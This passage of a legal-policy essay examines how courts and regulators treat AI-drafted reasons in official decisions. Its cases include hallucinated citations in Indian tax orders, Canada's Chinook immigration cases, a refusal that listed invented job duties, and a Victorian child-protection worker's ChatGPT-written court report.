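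In the same month, the Supreme Court of Canada decided *Cojocaru*, a claim for a child who suffered brain damage at birth. After a 30-day trial, the judge had awarded $4 million against a hospital and several of its staff. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs came almost word for word from the plaintiffs' written argument, without attribution, and that only 40 were entirely the judge's own. The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court reversed that order.

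Chief Justice McLachlin's judgment, which Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) quotes at length, starts from a presumption that judges do their job. Copying invalidates a judgment only if it would persuade a reasonable, well-informed observer that the judge had not considered the case independently and with an open mind. Everyone agreed that the reasons explained the result well enough for an appeal. The complaint was that they did not reflect the judge's thinking, and the Court held that copying alone could not prove this. It then reviewed the findings, found serious errors and left only one defendant liable. The copied reasons therefore survived the challenge to the judge's thinking but partly failed as a justification. Calder's letter might instead hold up as a justification but fail a challenge to the thinking behind it.

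### How far the comparison with copying holds

*Cojocaru* helps an official who uses an AI draft. If a judge may sign 321 copied paragraphs, a caseworker can hardly have a duty to be original. McLachlin also accepted that appeal judges sometimes borrow paragraphs from a law clerk. Unlike a party's lawyer, a model has no client. Before the ruling, ABLawg (2012), the University of Calgary's law blog, pointed out that copying from one side raised questions of bias that had not arisen in *Chang*, another case of copied reasons, though the appeal court ordered a rehearing there too. An AI draft avoids the bias problem only if the prompt leaves the outcome open. A model told to draft a refusal produces the case for one side, just as IG Markets' barrister did.

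The order of events weakens the comparison more. The judge in *Cojocaru* copied an argument he had received before deciding. It could have persuaded him, and if it did, the plaintiffs' words accurately stated his reasons. The model's point about the sister's training arrived after Calder's official had settled on refusal. It can become a reason only if the official reconsiders.

The hospital's lawyers also had an opportunity to answer the plaintiffs' case at trial, whereas Calder first learns of the point about her sister when she opens the letter. The judge had sat through 30 days of the case in open court, which was good evidence that he had engaged with it. That evidence supported the presumption that he had done his job. A caseworker who decides on paper may leave no sign of having thought about a claim except the letter itself, so a court that extends the presumption to AI-drafted letters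 has much less evidence to support it.

Labelling the letter as AI-assisted would not solve this. McLachlin observed that naming the source of a copied passage does not show that the judge thought about it. In *Justice Shortchanged*, Chong takes a stricter view of judges than the courts did but agrees about attribution, arguing that a losing litigant may justifiably resent a judgment that largely reproduces the opponent's prose, even if the judge acknowledges the source and the judgment is sound. A label would give Calder a reason to distrust the letter but would not explain why she lost.

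### Invented precedents in Indian orders

Indian courts have met a cruder form of the problem, in which the drafted reasons also fail as a justification. In October 2025 the Bombay High Court considered a tax assessment against KMG Wires, a company that had declared income of ₹3.09 crore (a crore is ten million). An officer had assessed its income at ₹27.91 crore. Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* reports that the officer cited three judgments that do not exist and ignored a supplier's detailed response. The tax department's lawyer admitted that nobody could find the judgments and called them an error. The judges treated the case as a fundamental breach of natural justice, the Indian and English term for fair procedure. They warned officials not to rely "blindly" on AI results and ordered a fresh decision after a personal hearing. The officer must also give the company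 seven days' notice of any judgment he proposes to cite. That condition is sensible because the company has the strongest motive to look the judgment up.

An indirect tax commissioner's September 2025 order against Marhabba Overseas had a subtler fault. The commissioner rejected four defences and cited case law against each. The Gujarat High Court's interim order, which TaxGuru's *Marhabba Overseas Private Limited Vs Union of India & Ors* reproduces, records the company's objections. Two of the judgments concerned the classification of goods or services and had nothing to do with the defences. The commissioner attributed two others to the wrong court. One of these had favoured the taxpayer, and the other was about the meaning of a manufacturing process. All four faulty citations could be traced, with some effort, to real cases, so an official who checked only whether the cases existed might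 have passed them. The High Court called the reasoning "flawed and deceptive" and inferred that the commissioner had followed AI-generated citations without reading the judgments. It granted the company interim relief and proposed to set standards for officials who cite case law.

In *Faiz Enterprises*, a probationary state tax officer admitted that he had used AI to draft an order citing non-existent and irrelevant judgments. He apologised, blamed inexperience and took a training course. According to Bar & Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026), the state agreed to reconsider, and the High Court set the order aside on 20 August 2026. The court added that officers who breach the tax department's new instructions on AI, issued two days earlier, will be in contempt of court.

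The Supreme Court of India had gone furthest seven weeks earlier, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A bank wanted to start insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loan. A company law tribunal allowed this, relying on six judgments, and an appeal tribunal agreed, repeating the same six. The Supreme Court looked for all of them. Three of the citations led to nothing, and the other three led to real judgments that did not contain the quoted passages. The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited the judgments and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

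The Court set both orders aside. It held that a decision resting on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result, and that courts must set a decision aside "even if an iota of fake or hallucinated material enters" the process. It told the first tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks, and said that its ruling did not affect the rightful use of AI. "No decision" cannot be quite literal, because the orders still had to be set aside, but in practice the ruling requires courts to quash such decisions automatically. The judgment refers to courts and adjudicating authorities, which probably includes tax officers who decide disputes. It is less clear whether it covers a caseworker who awards a benefit.

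### Should it matter whether the error changed the result?

Most courts would ask whether an error was material. *Porter* requires substantial prejudice. English courts must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same, and the American Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to take account of "prejudicial error". The bank could have succeeded under such a test. Its debtor's guarantee expressly provided that it would survive a merger, and the appeal tribunal relied on that clause as well as on the judgments. If the tribunal allows the application again, the parties will have spent time and money to reach the same result.

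An automatic rule can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. A claimant who waited a year for a benefit could lose it because the official included an unnecessary and faulty citation in the award. It is also unclear what counts as an iota. One of the citations in *Marhabba* had a wrong page number, which might be a hallucination or the kind of typing mistake people made long before AI. The number of decisions at risk may be large. If a tool invents 1% of its citations and an order contains ten, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. Even if the tool invents only 0.1%, the chance is about 1%.

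Those figures also support the Supreme Court's position, because a few minutes' checking would bring them close to zero. An official has no legitimate reason to cite a judgment without opening it, and a rule with no exceptions gives agencies a strong motive to make officials read what they cite. A materiality test gives them a weaker motive, particularly when a model can produce six supporting points as easily as one, because the agency can concede the invented point and rely on the other five.

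A better argument for the strict rule, though the Court did not put it this way, concerns the test for materiality. A judge removes the faulty reason and asks whether the official would have decided the same way on the remaining reasons. This works if those reasons are an honest report of the official's thinking, but if a model wrote them all, they reveal little about what the official would have done. The judge is then left to decide whether the outcome is right, which is the official's job.

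A presumption that the error was material would address most of these points. Once an applicant shows that the reasons rely on an invented source, the court would apply the presumption unless the agency proves, with evidence other than the drafted text, that the official had reached the same conclusion on independent grounds. A note written before the draft would be enough. The rule would still punish carelessness, since an agency that kept no notes would nearly always lose. A favourable decision should stand unless someone with a real interest challenges it.

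### Should agencies let models draft reasons at all?

Pasquale and Malgieri, in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, oppose using AI-drafted reasons in official decisions. They imagine a system that scores disability claims by how closely the words resemble those in past successful claims. Nobody can turn the score into an intelligible story about the claimant, so the agency asks a language model to write one. They object that this text, however polished, would be a "misleading post hoc" construct, fitted to a result the system reached another way. The claimant would waste an appeal attacking reasons that had no effect on the decision. They see a good case for excluding chatbots' output from administrative and judicial decisions entirely, because the leading models are opaque and possibly biased. They would let the scoring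 system grant urgent and obvious claims without individual reasons, as a kind of emergency measure outside the ordinary legal process, but never let it refuse a plausible one.

Their example is extreme because no person decides the claim, but another of their arguments applies to Calder's official. A judge writing an opinion may have to reread the statute, discover that a first impression was wrong and change the result. A drafting tool can "short-circuit" this process by burying the judge's doubts under analysis that supports the original view, and Pasquale and Malgieri expect a better tool to do so more often. The Supreme Court of Canada likewise observed in *Vavilov* that careful drafting can alert decision-makers to flaws in their reasoning. This argument about drafting is more durable than Pasquale and Malgieri's claim that a system which predicts the next word cannot reliably identify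 the grounds for a decision. That claim has become less convincing as models have improved.

Coglianese, the *Notice & Comment* contributor who asked ChatGPT about the ozone standard, is much more permissive in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*. He compares ChatGPT's answer to the opinions of an overconfident taxi driver. To issue a new standard lawfully, an agency would need a record showing that officials had reviewed the health evidence, compared alternatives and developed a reasoned explanation for their choice. But he does not object to AI helping to draft or edit documents, or doing other work that an agency might give to a junior employee. He would also let a model help make decisions if the agency has validated it, and he thinks that deliberately refusing to use a tool proven to be better would almost certainly be arbitrary.

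Validation means testing the tool against known results or human decisions, which is possible only where a task repeats. The Environmental Protection Agency sets one national standard per pollutant, so there is no success rate to measure. Benefit claims repeat, and an agency might show that a model reaches the right outcome more often than its staff. That would strongly justify the outcomes as a group, but it would not show why a particular official refused a particular claimant. Coglianese's test therefore does little for the reporting function.

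Many officials will be attracted to the simpler view that drafting help is harmless if the official checks the text and adopts it. *Cojocaru* supports this view, since the Court cared whether the judge had thought, not who had written the sentences. According to Pasquale and Malgieri, the American law professor Eugene Volokh goes further and would accept AI-written rationales for human judges' decisions if expert judges could not tell them from human work. Pasquale and Malgieri reply that the law changes, so the test would have to be repeated constantly. The test also measures only whether a text would pass as a good justification, and Calder's letter might easily pass.

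Pasquale separately rejects the comparison between a model and a law clerk who drafts for a judge. He argues that a clerk has some experience of the world in which the dispute arose, and that the law may in any case require the decision-maker's own engagement. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had considered only a summary of representations concerning a site that was sacred to Aboriginal women. Justice Burchett said that the minister could have help in finding out the facts and arguments, but "cannot simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". The sentence about Calder's sister is such an assessment. Still, an official who goes back to the diary, considers the point and agrees with it has made their own assessment, and the model has done no more than a shrewd colleague might.

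So the adoption view is right in principle, but the official has to check more than whether the draft is accurate. An official who reads the letter only for errors will leave in the sentence saying that Calder's sister has no medical training, because it is true. The official should also ask whether they would reconsider the refusal if that sentence turned out to be wrong. If the sister proved to be a nurse and the official would still refuse without reconsidering, her lack of training was never a reason and should come out of the letter. The official must also ask whether the letter omits anything that did influence the refusal, because checking the draft against the file will not reveal that.

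## How can an applicant show that AI shaped the decision?

Ruth Calder's letter would read the same whether or not the official thought again about her sister's diary after the model drafted the refusal. To prove in court that the official did not, she would need to know how the official handled the draft. Visa applicants in Canada have been trying to prove something similar for several years, and their Federal Court cases are the main body of law on the problem. Most concern Chinook, a tool much simpler than a chatbot.

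### What Chinook does

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) developed Chinook in 2018 to handle growing numbers of applications to visit, study or work in the country temporarily. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes Chinook as a Microsoft Excel tool that displays information from the department's main case system in one view instead of several screens. According to IRCC, Chinook contains no AI, does not make or recommend decisions, and is optional for officers. A sample study in December 2020 found efficiency gains of 18–30% in overseas offices.

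Chinook has separate modules for different stages of the work. Officers review an application in Module 3 and decide it in Module 4.

| Function | What the officer gets | What remains on the case file |
|---|---|---|
| File management | Applications sorted by their current status | The status |
| Indicator management | Warnings about trends or particular concerns, and keywords such as "wedding" that suggest faster handling | The indicator, or "N/A" if there was none |
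| Review (Module 3) | Details such as age and marital status in columns, with space for working notes | The details, but not the notes |
| Decision (Module 4) | Template reasons for refusal, which the officer can edit | The final reasons |

IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, describes other IRCC systems that do use machine learning. Some sort visa applications and approve the eligibility part of straightforward ones. Since 2023, another has searched past cases of confirmed fraud for patterns, so that staff can check similar applications more closely. The department says that this tool's results do not go directly to the officers who decide. But AI may have influenced how an application was handled before anyone opened it in Chinook, so an applicant who complains about Chinook may be complaining about the wrong tool.

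### The cases of 2023

IRCC wanted an early court ruling approving Chinook. According to *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026), in 2021 the department told Will Tao, an immigration lawyer, that it planned to file an affidavit in another applicant's case, *Ocran*. It had chosen *Ocran* to test whether its court records were complete without Chinook's spreadsheets, which it did not keep. The Federal Court dismissed the challenge in February 2022 without deciding whether the records were complete.

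Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, wanted a work permit to start a business installing and servicing lifts and escalators in British Columbia. An officer in Ankara refused him because his business plan forecast a first-year profit of more than $540,000 without evidence of a single client, and because the officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada when the permit expired. Haghshenas argued that the decision came from Microsoft's AI "in the form of 'Chinook' software", and that it could not be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. The judgment records no evidence from him about what the software did with his application.

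Justice Brown (2023) dismissed the case. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the officer's input, but held that a decision stands or falls on its reasonableness "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". Any other rule, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance". He was probably wrong to accept that AI was involved. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, points out that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked and that the government had not rebutted the applicant's account of it. If the department is right that Chinook is a spreadsheet, Canada's leading statement on AI in official decisions comes from a case that did not involve AI.

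In *Raja*, decided later that spring, the applicant made a more specific complaint. He said Chinook extracted information about many applications at once and generated notes in "a fraction of the time", so nobody had properly assessed his work permit application. This time the government responded, objecting that he had not identified anything the officer had missed because of the tool. Justice Ahmed agreed. An applicant could argue that Chinook had made a particular decision unfair, but this applicant had offered no evidence connecting the tool to any unfairness in his case.

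Two students did better within weeks by challenging the officers' reasons. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes consisted largely of stock sentences that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond did not object to stock sentences as such, but he set the refusal aside because these made no sense on the facts. In *Khosravi*, he found that a stock sentence did not show that the officer had understood the applicant's study plan. He did not know whether Chinook was the cause, but he warned that if a tool gives an officer "a truncated vision of the application", the decision may well be unreasonable.

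### Eleven hundred pages about a spreadsheet

The most thorough attempt to prove what Chinook does came in *Mehrara* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara had studied chemical engineering and run a production workshop in Iran until the pandemic halted it. She wanted to take a master's degree in management at a Canadian university and then start again. Her son would come with her, while her husband stayed behind. The officer thought that travelling with her child weakened her ties to Iran, and saw no "logical progression" in her plans. According to the case notes, the officer had used "Chinook 3+".

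Her lawyers filed a 1,105-page affidavit by Tao, who by then was also researching automation in government, and they had the officer's answers from cross-examination. They argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. They pointed out that the officer had not produced the user manuals, that her affidavit resembled another officer's, and that by their calculation she had spent very little time on the file. Justice Battista (2024) found the argument speculative, because government lawyers might have suggested the wording of both affidavits and the estimate of the officer's time rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed.

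The lawyers in *Carrascalao*, the Australian case of the minister who cancelled two visas in one evening, won with a similar argument, but they could trace the movement of his papers between offices. A Canadian applicant would need equivalent computer records, such as a log of when the officer opened each document.

Mehrara's lawyers also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers have considered all the evidence. Battista refused because officers would then have to list and analyse every document. But he added that the presumption should not be hard to displace when the reasons ignore important evidence, and Mehrara won on that basis. The officer had not explained why she doubted a study plan that answered most of her concerns, or why travelling with one close relative and leaving another behind made return unlikely.

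The dispute over documents matters more for later cases. Every day, IRCC deleted all the material that Chinook generated, so Mehrara's lawyers had not asked for an order to produce it. Battista said that a request for production was still the right procedure. If it turned up nothing, the court could consider the missing information when deciding whether the officer had justified the decision. He then decided that this case didn't need the material, because working notes are an officer's passing thoughts, which are "only marginally relevant" once there are reasons. The file showed no risk indicator, and the officer did not know what the indicators were. Apart from the notes, the spreadsheets only arranged information that the department kept elsewhere.

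Under this reasoning, the error alleged in the application determines which documents are relevant, but an applicant who suspects the tool may need those documents to identify the error. Battista seems to have been uneasy about this. He warned that the result could differ in other cases, especially where risk indicators were present, and that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". He wrote that requiring officials to justify their use of power means little if nobody has a basic understanding of how they use it.

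### "Clear evidence"

The next two cases made the burden on applicants more explicit. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), an officer refused a woman an open work permit. She argued that the speed of the decision, and the almost identical reasons the officer gave her relatives, showed that Chinook had made it. According to Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*, the court found this speculative. It said that different reasons would have been more worrying, since the family had relied on the same documents, and that the officer's reasons applied the law to her facts.

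In *Pjetracaj* (2025), a man seeking a visitor visa argued that the officer had delegated the decision to Chinook, and that using Chinook displaced the presumption that officers consider all the evidence. He could not show that the officer had used it. The court rejected his argument and stated that, "without clear evidence", using the tool raises no issue of fairness or reasonableness.

Mondaq raises the question of whether "clear evidence" is a new standard of proof. The phrase could just mean that an applicant must link the tool to a specific fault, as *Raja* required, which is reasonable. A higher standard would be hard to defend, because the applicant is the party without the information. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, observes that applicants must show how technology affected a decision when the evidence they need is often unavailable. Lord Sales would move the burden of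 explanation to the authority in this situation, at least when there are signs of a systemic problem.

The reported cases may also make applicants' evidence look weaker than it is. Prehar writes that the government settled many early challenges to Chinook before a hearing. If it settled mainly the ones it expected to lose, the cases that reached judges were mostly ones it expected to win.

### When the reasons fail anyway

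*Horvath*, decided on 3 November 2026, shows the *Haghshenas* principle working well. Canada had given a Hungarian man refugee status in 2016. In 2024 the Refugee Protection Division, part of the country's Immigration and Refugee Board, took it away because a Hungarian court had convicted him of harassing his former partner. The case depended largely on whether harassment was a "serious" crime under the Refugee Convention. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reports that the board member settled the point by quoting the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently held that it was. Justice Grant found that the quotation appeared in none of the court's rulings. He said that forgetting to cite a real authority would not have mattered, but this quotation appeared to answer the central question. He sent the case back because of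 this and other errors.

Nobody raised AI in *Horvath*. The applicant's lawyer does not think the member used it, and suspects that the member carelessly misread a large volume of case law. The board directs its members not to use AI in their decisions. An invented quotation is therefore weak evidence that AI wrote a text, but the applicant did not need to prove that it had. Requiring him to establish the source of the error would have helped only the government.

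The same is true of *Safarian* and *Mehrara*, where both applicants won without proving anything about Chinook. Karas and Asadi (2026) conclude in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that a general objection to the tool is not enough without a concrete error. This helps most people with a bad refusal, because they can compare the reasons with what they submitted and don't need an expert witness.

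Yet Brown treated AI as irrelevant both because judicial review concerns the fairness and reasonableness of the decision and because an officer had made it. Applicants who complain of AI often dispute that an officer made the decision. If no officer did, good reasons cannot repair the defect, just as the merits of the agriculture minister's objection could not save the planning decision in *Lavender*. The rules against delegation and fettering are there to protect the decision-making process, so putting process first is not a flaw in them.

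Language models widen the gap. Suppose Mehrara's officer had given her application to a model and asked for a refusal that addressed the evidence. The model might have written that she already had the management skills the degree would teach, and that she had not explained why a shorter course in Iran would not be enough. It would have mentioned the workshop, the pandemic and her engineering background. A court applying *Vavilov* might well uphold those reasons, even if the officer had never opened the study plan.

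Judges caught the inattention in the Chinook cases because the sentences in the reasons would have suited almost any applicant, but a model can tailor every sentence to the applicant. Using a model also weakens the presumption that Battista preserved. He reasoned that a court can tell whether an officer considered an important document by checking whether the reasons discuss it, but a model can generate that discussion even if the officer has not read the document.

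Where an official has discretion, the applicant is entitled to have someone exercise it, and a different official might lawfully have said yes. A defender of *Haghshenas* could reply that the law requires only that a refusal be justified, and that a second officer would probably refuse again for the same reasons. That is sometimes true. But Brown's principle, though sound for errors that appear in the reasons, is a weak justification for not asking who made the decision, particularly when there is some evidence that a model wrote the reasons.

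### The immunologist and the control panels

In February 2026 IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was doing research and teaching at McMaster University. The letter said that her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. According to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a newspaper column by a Canadian lawyer, the letter described her job as electrical work that included wiring control circuits, making control panels and panels for robots, programming, and fixing faults. Adé had never done any of this and had not claimed to.

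The letter also carried a notice that generative AI had supported the processing of her application. According to the Toronto Star, this was believed to be the first such notice in an immigration refusal. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post by haroldbasset, quotes the newspaper's account of the rest of the notice, which stated that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the department had not used generative AI "to make or recommend a decision". Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, could not understand how a person had checked those duties and said, "I would love to see what the officer saw."

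Adé asked IRCC to reconsider, and it reopened the file. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026), which gets his nationality wrong, reports the department's public explanation that a human officer made the decision and generative AI played no role in the decision-making process. That does not explain where the control panels came from. A model may have invented them or accurately summarised another applicant's documents, or an officer may have pasted notes into the wrong file without any help from AI. The generated text and the documents given to the model would probably show which of these happened.

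The department's statements about generative AI are hard to reconcile unless "decision-making" has a narrow meaning. In November 2024, IRCC told Parliament that it used no external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024). In its February 2026 briefing note, IRCC said it did not allow generative AI to support those decisions, but that it did use it to create summaries and had just launched an internal chatbot for staff. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published at about the time of Adé's refusal, classes creating summaries among low-risk administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process".

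Adé's case shows why that classification fails. The refusal depended on a description of her duties. If a model wrote that description, the model influenced the decision, whether or not it recommended anything, just as the officials in *Peko-Wallsend* influenced their minister's decision by what they left out of his brief. In the strategy, IRCC also promises to label AI output with the system that produced it and to check it rigorously against reliable sources. The notice, as reported, names no system, and if anyone checked the description, they missed that it gave an immunologist the duties of an electrician.

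Adé would probably have won in court under *Haghshenas* without mentioning AI, because the reasons contradicted her evidence. She was lucky that the error was absurd. If the text had only left out two of her real duties, the letter would have looked like an ordinary refusal, and the notice would have stated that an officer had checked it.

### How courts elsewhere get at the evidence

American courts start from much the same position as Canadian courts. Under the presumption of regularity, they assume that officials have done their duty unless clear evidence shows otherwise. The fourth *Morgan* case, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), protects officials further. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the Kansas City stockyard rates again after losing in 1938, and the traders questioned him at trial about how closely he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. The Supreme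 Court said that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". Courts do not question judges about how they reached their judgments, and the Supreme Court thought that administrators deserved the same respect.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) made an exception for decisions without formal findings. The transport secretary had approved a motorway through a Memphis park, although a statute forbade this if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. He had made no formal findings, and the government defended his decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court sent the case back for review of the full record that had been before him, and said the trial judge could also require officials to testify. Where findings exist, a challenger must make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before officials can be required to testify.

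This rule gave agencies a good reason to write down their findings at the time of the decision, because those findings protected officials from questioning. When a person had to write them, they were also decent evidence that someone had thought about the case. A language model can now write them in seconds, so an agency can protect its officials from questioning even if nobody has thought about the case. An invented source or a record of one-sided prompts might be the strong showing that *Overton Park* requires, but an applicant usually needs questioning or disclosure to discover the prompts. The plaintiffs in the humanities grants case, unusually, had both Fox's prompt and his sworn testimony.

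English law requires more of the government. A public authority facing judicial review has a duty of candour, which requires it to give the court a full and accurate explanation of the relevant facts, including those that damage its case. In *R v Lancashire County Council, ex parte Huddleston* (1986), Sir John Donaldson said that the process should take place "with all the cards face upwards on the table", since the authority starts with most of the cards. The applicant is entitled to an explanation without having to name a document, which would have eased the circular problem in *Mehrara*. If Calder had an arguable case that nobody considered the diary, the department would have to explain how the official dealt with it, and it could hardly do so honestly without mentioning the model.

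What a department discloses under the duty of candour depends on what its lawyers look for and find. In 2022 the High Court held that the Home Office had breached the duty in a case about migrants who had crossed the Channel in small boats. The department had at first denied having a blanket policy of seizing their phones. The department's lawyers may not know that a caseworker pasted an interview into a chatbot. The duty also helps only people who bring a claim, and an asylum applicant who does not know that the Home Office uses AI may see nothing to challenge.

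Anyone can make an access-to-information request, whether or not they have a case. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* takes *Mehrara* to suggest that campaigners should rely more on these requests and on changes to legislation. According to the article, nothing in the officer's reasons suggested that Chinook had made the decision unreasonable or unfair, and the missing material had little to do with the applicants' challenge. The article also says the result fits deliberative secrecy, the rule that shields an official's internal deliberations unless there is some reason to suspect unlawfulness. One lawyer's request produced a chart, included in Prehar's article, that shows IRCC sorting applications into high, medium and low complexity. Requests in Britain produced the failure rates for the Home Office's interview summaries.

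Access requests work less well for a single refusal. IRCC withholds the keywords behind its risk indicators because publishing them could help fraudsters. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, a lawyer said that the records available to applicants contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part. Another lawyer said that she had seen risk-indicator language in only a handful of the thousands of files she had reviewed. The department normally has 30 days to answer a request, but someone refused inside Canada normally has only 15 days to go to court. A request also can't recover a spreadsheet that the department deleted the same evening.

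### Do prompts and outputs belong in the record?

The record is the set of documents that were before the decision-maker and that a reviewing court examines. On Battista's reasoning in *Mehrara*, a language model's output should often be relevant, even though the case may seem to exclude an official's exchanges with a model because a prompt resembles a working note. Battista excluded the Chinook material partly because Chinook, "at least in its current iteration", adds no outside information and does not rework or characterise the evidence. A language model's summary does characterise the evidence, and a model can add information from its training.

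The case for including AI output in the record is strongest when an official used it as a source of facts. If an officer relied on a generated list of Adé's duties, that list was before the officer just as her reference letters were. A court that sees only the letters will review a different file from the one the officer used. The record should also include the prompt, because a summary written in answer to "What signs of fraud are there in this file?" means something different from a neutral summary. Any standing instructions that shaped the output should be included too, though an agency may have good reason to show some of them only to the judge.

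Drafting is harder to classify. An official may ask for three versions of a paragraph, or test an argument and then abandon it. American courts usually leave such exchanges between colleagues out of the record. The federal appeals court in Washington did so in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), because officials who expect publication may stop speaking frankly. An official who consults a chatbot needs the same protection. If every prompt went to the other side, the official in Martin Hale's case might avoid asking for the strongest argument in Hale's favour, for fear that a lawyer would later quote it. Battista also thought that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to read every passing thought, and a long chat can contain many.

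Calder's case is an argument against excluding drafts altogether. The prompt asking for reasons to refuse is the only evidence that the official had settled on refusal before the point about her sister's training came up. If the law treats that exchange as private deliberation, the one document that could show the letter to be untrue will stay hidden.

A workable rule would require the agency to keep the whole exchange but not always to disclose it. The agency would automatically put into the record any output the official used to learn about the case, along with the prompt. Drafting exchanges would stay private unless the applicant could point to something specific, such as a fact that appears nowhere in the file or a reason that contradicts the official's notes. A judge could read the exchange first and decide whether the applicant should see it. The applicant's burden would be lower than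 "a strong showing of bad faith", as it should be, because an official who carelessly signs a generated letter may have acted in good faith.

Keeping the exchange is a modest burden compared with what the Canadian board already asks of the people who appear before it, though agencies may object that it falls on officials who have done nothing wrong. The IRB's practice notice requires a party who used AI to create or materially change text in a document to declare this in the document and name the person who checked the content. Rerunning the prompt later would not show what the officer read, because the supplier may have changed the model, and even the same model can give a different answer. The original exchange would also help an officer who did the work properly, because it could show that the officer asked about the diary, corrected the summary and rejected a draft.

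## What have investigations of welfare and child protection agencies found?

Applicants seldom see what an official typed into a chatbot, and even investigators with statutory powers do not always find out. Regulators and researchers have studied several agencies whose staff use language models to write reports, summarise records and draft rulings. They have learned much about the text these models produce, but much less about how officials use it.

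### A report to the Children's Court

When child protection workers in the Australian state of Victoria think a child is unsafe at home, they can ask the Children's Court for an order. They support the application with a report giving their own assessment of the risks to the child and of what the parents can provide. In about September 2023, a worker used ChatGPT to draft one of these reports. It was about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders.

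In September 2024, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, published *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*. It concentrates on how the worker's report described a child's doll. The report recorded that the father had used the doll for sexual purposes, but later presented it as a strength of the parents because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The department told OVIC that this wording played down the risk to the child.

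Other signs of AI text included American spelling, nonsensical sentences and elaborate praise of the adults, although the department's guide asks for clear and concise writing. The worker admitted using ChatGPT. OVIC also thought the doll passage so inappropriate that no human practitioner could reasonably have written it.

The worker's manager had reviewed and approved the report. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department read it and became suspicious. The department withdrew the report and filed a new one. The faulty version did not change the department's or the court's decisions about the child.

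The contradiction over the doll is unusually good evidence about the worker's own judgment, because the department was arguing that the child was in danger, and a worker who had weighed that passage would hardly have left it in. The worker said they used ChatGPT to save time and to turn bullet points into more professional paragraphs, and that they checked and modified its output. These reports have to cover a family's strengths as well as the risks. If the worker asked for material on strengths, the model may have searched the notes for some, just as it would search for signs of fraud if an official asked only for those.

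Neither the department nor OVIC had a copy of the worker's exchange with ChatGPT, so nobody can confirm whether the worker entered personal information. The department's logs showed that staff had visited the ChatGPT website but not what they typed there. The worker denied entering names or other personal information. OVIC concluded that the worker probably had, partly because names appeared throughout the passages that appeared to be AI-generated and colleagues described the worker entering clients' names while demonstrating the tool.

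OVIC said the error occurred because language models do not reason or understand context. That explanation is now dated, and a current model would be more likely to notice the conflict over the doll. But it would also be less likely to produce the odd spelling and gushing praise that help readers recognise AI text. The worker and the manager both approved a report that contradicted itself, and a better model would not make either of them read more carefully.

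### The wider review and the ban

The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year. It found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them, in documents including court reports, case notes and risk assessments. One suspect passage praised a mother's "unwavering dedication", and another described a dirty house, including its empty pizza boxes, in the style of a novel. The reviewers thought none of these documents could have distorted the assessment of risk as much as the first report. OVIC examined nine samples and agreed.

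The figure of 100 is rough. The unit's risk assessments already had problems with depth, so reviewers often could not tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed. They would also have missed generated text that someone had edited well. Applying the same criteria to documents the unit wrote before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would help estimate the number of false alarms. If reviewers flagged 5% of those documents, about 40 of the 100 cases could be false alarms.

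ChatGPT use in the rest of the department was common but hard to interpret. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The department emailed them to ask what they had used it for, and ten replied. Their answers included translation, study and writing a small program for Outlook. The low response is not surprising, since their employer was asking about a tool that had just caused a scandal.

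OVIC found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. The department had only general policies on technology and privacy, and had not trained front-line staff on generative AI. OVIC ordered it to forbid child protection staff to use such tools and to block 15 of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grammarly. The department also had to watch for new tools and keep these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The department accepted the findings but called the case isolated. It also said OVIC had not found that any staff used generative AI for sensitive work, but OVIC replied that it had found such use.

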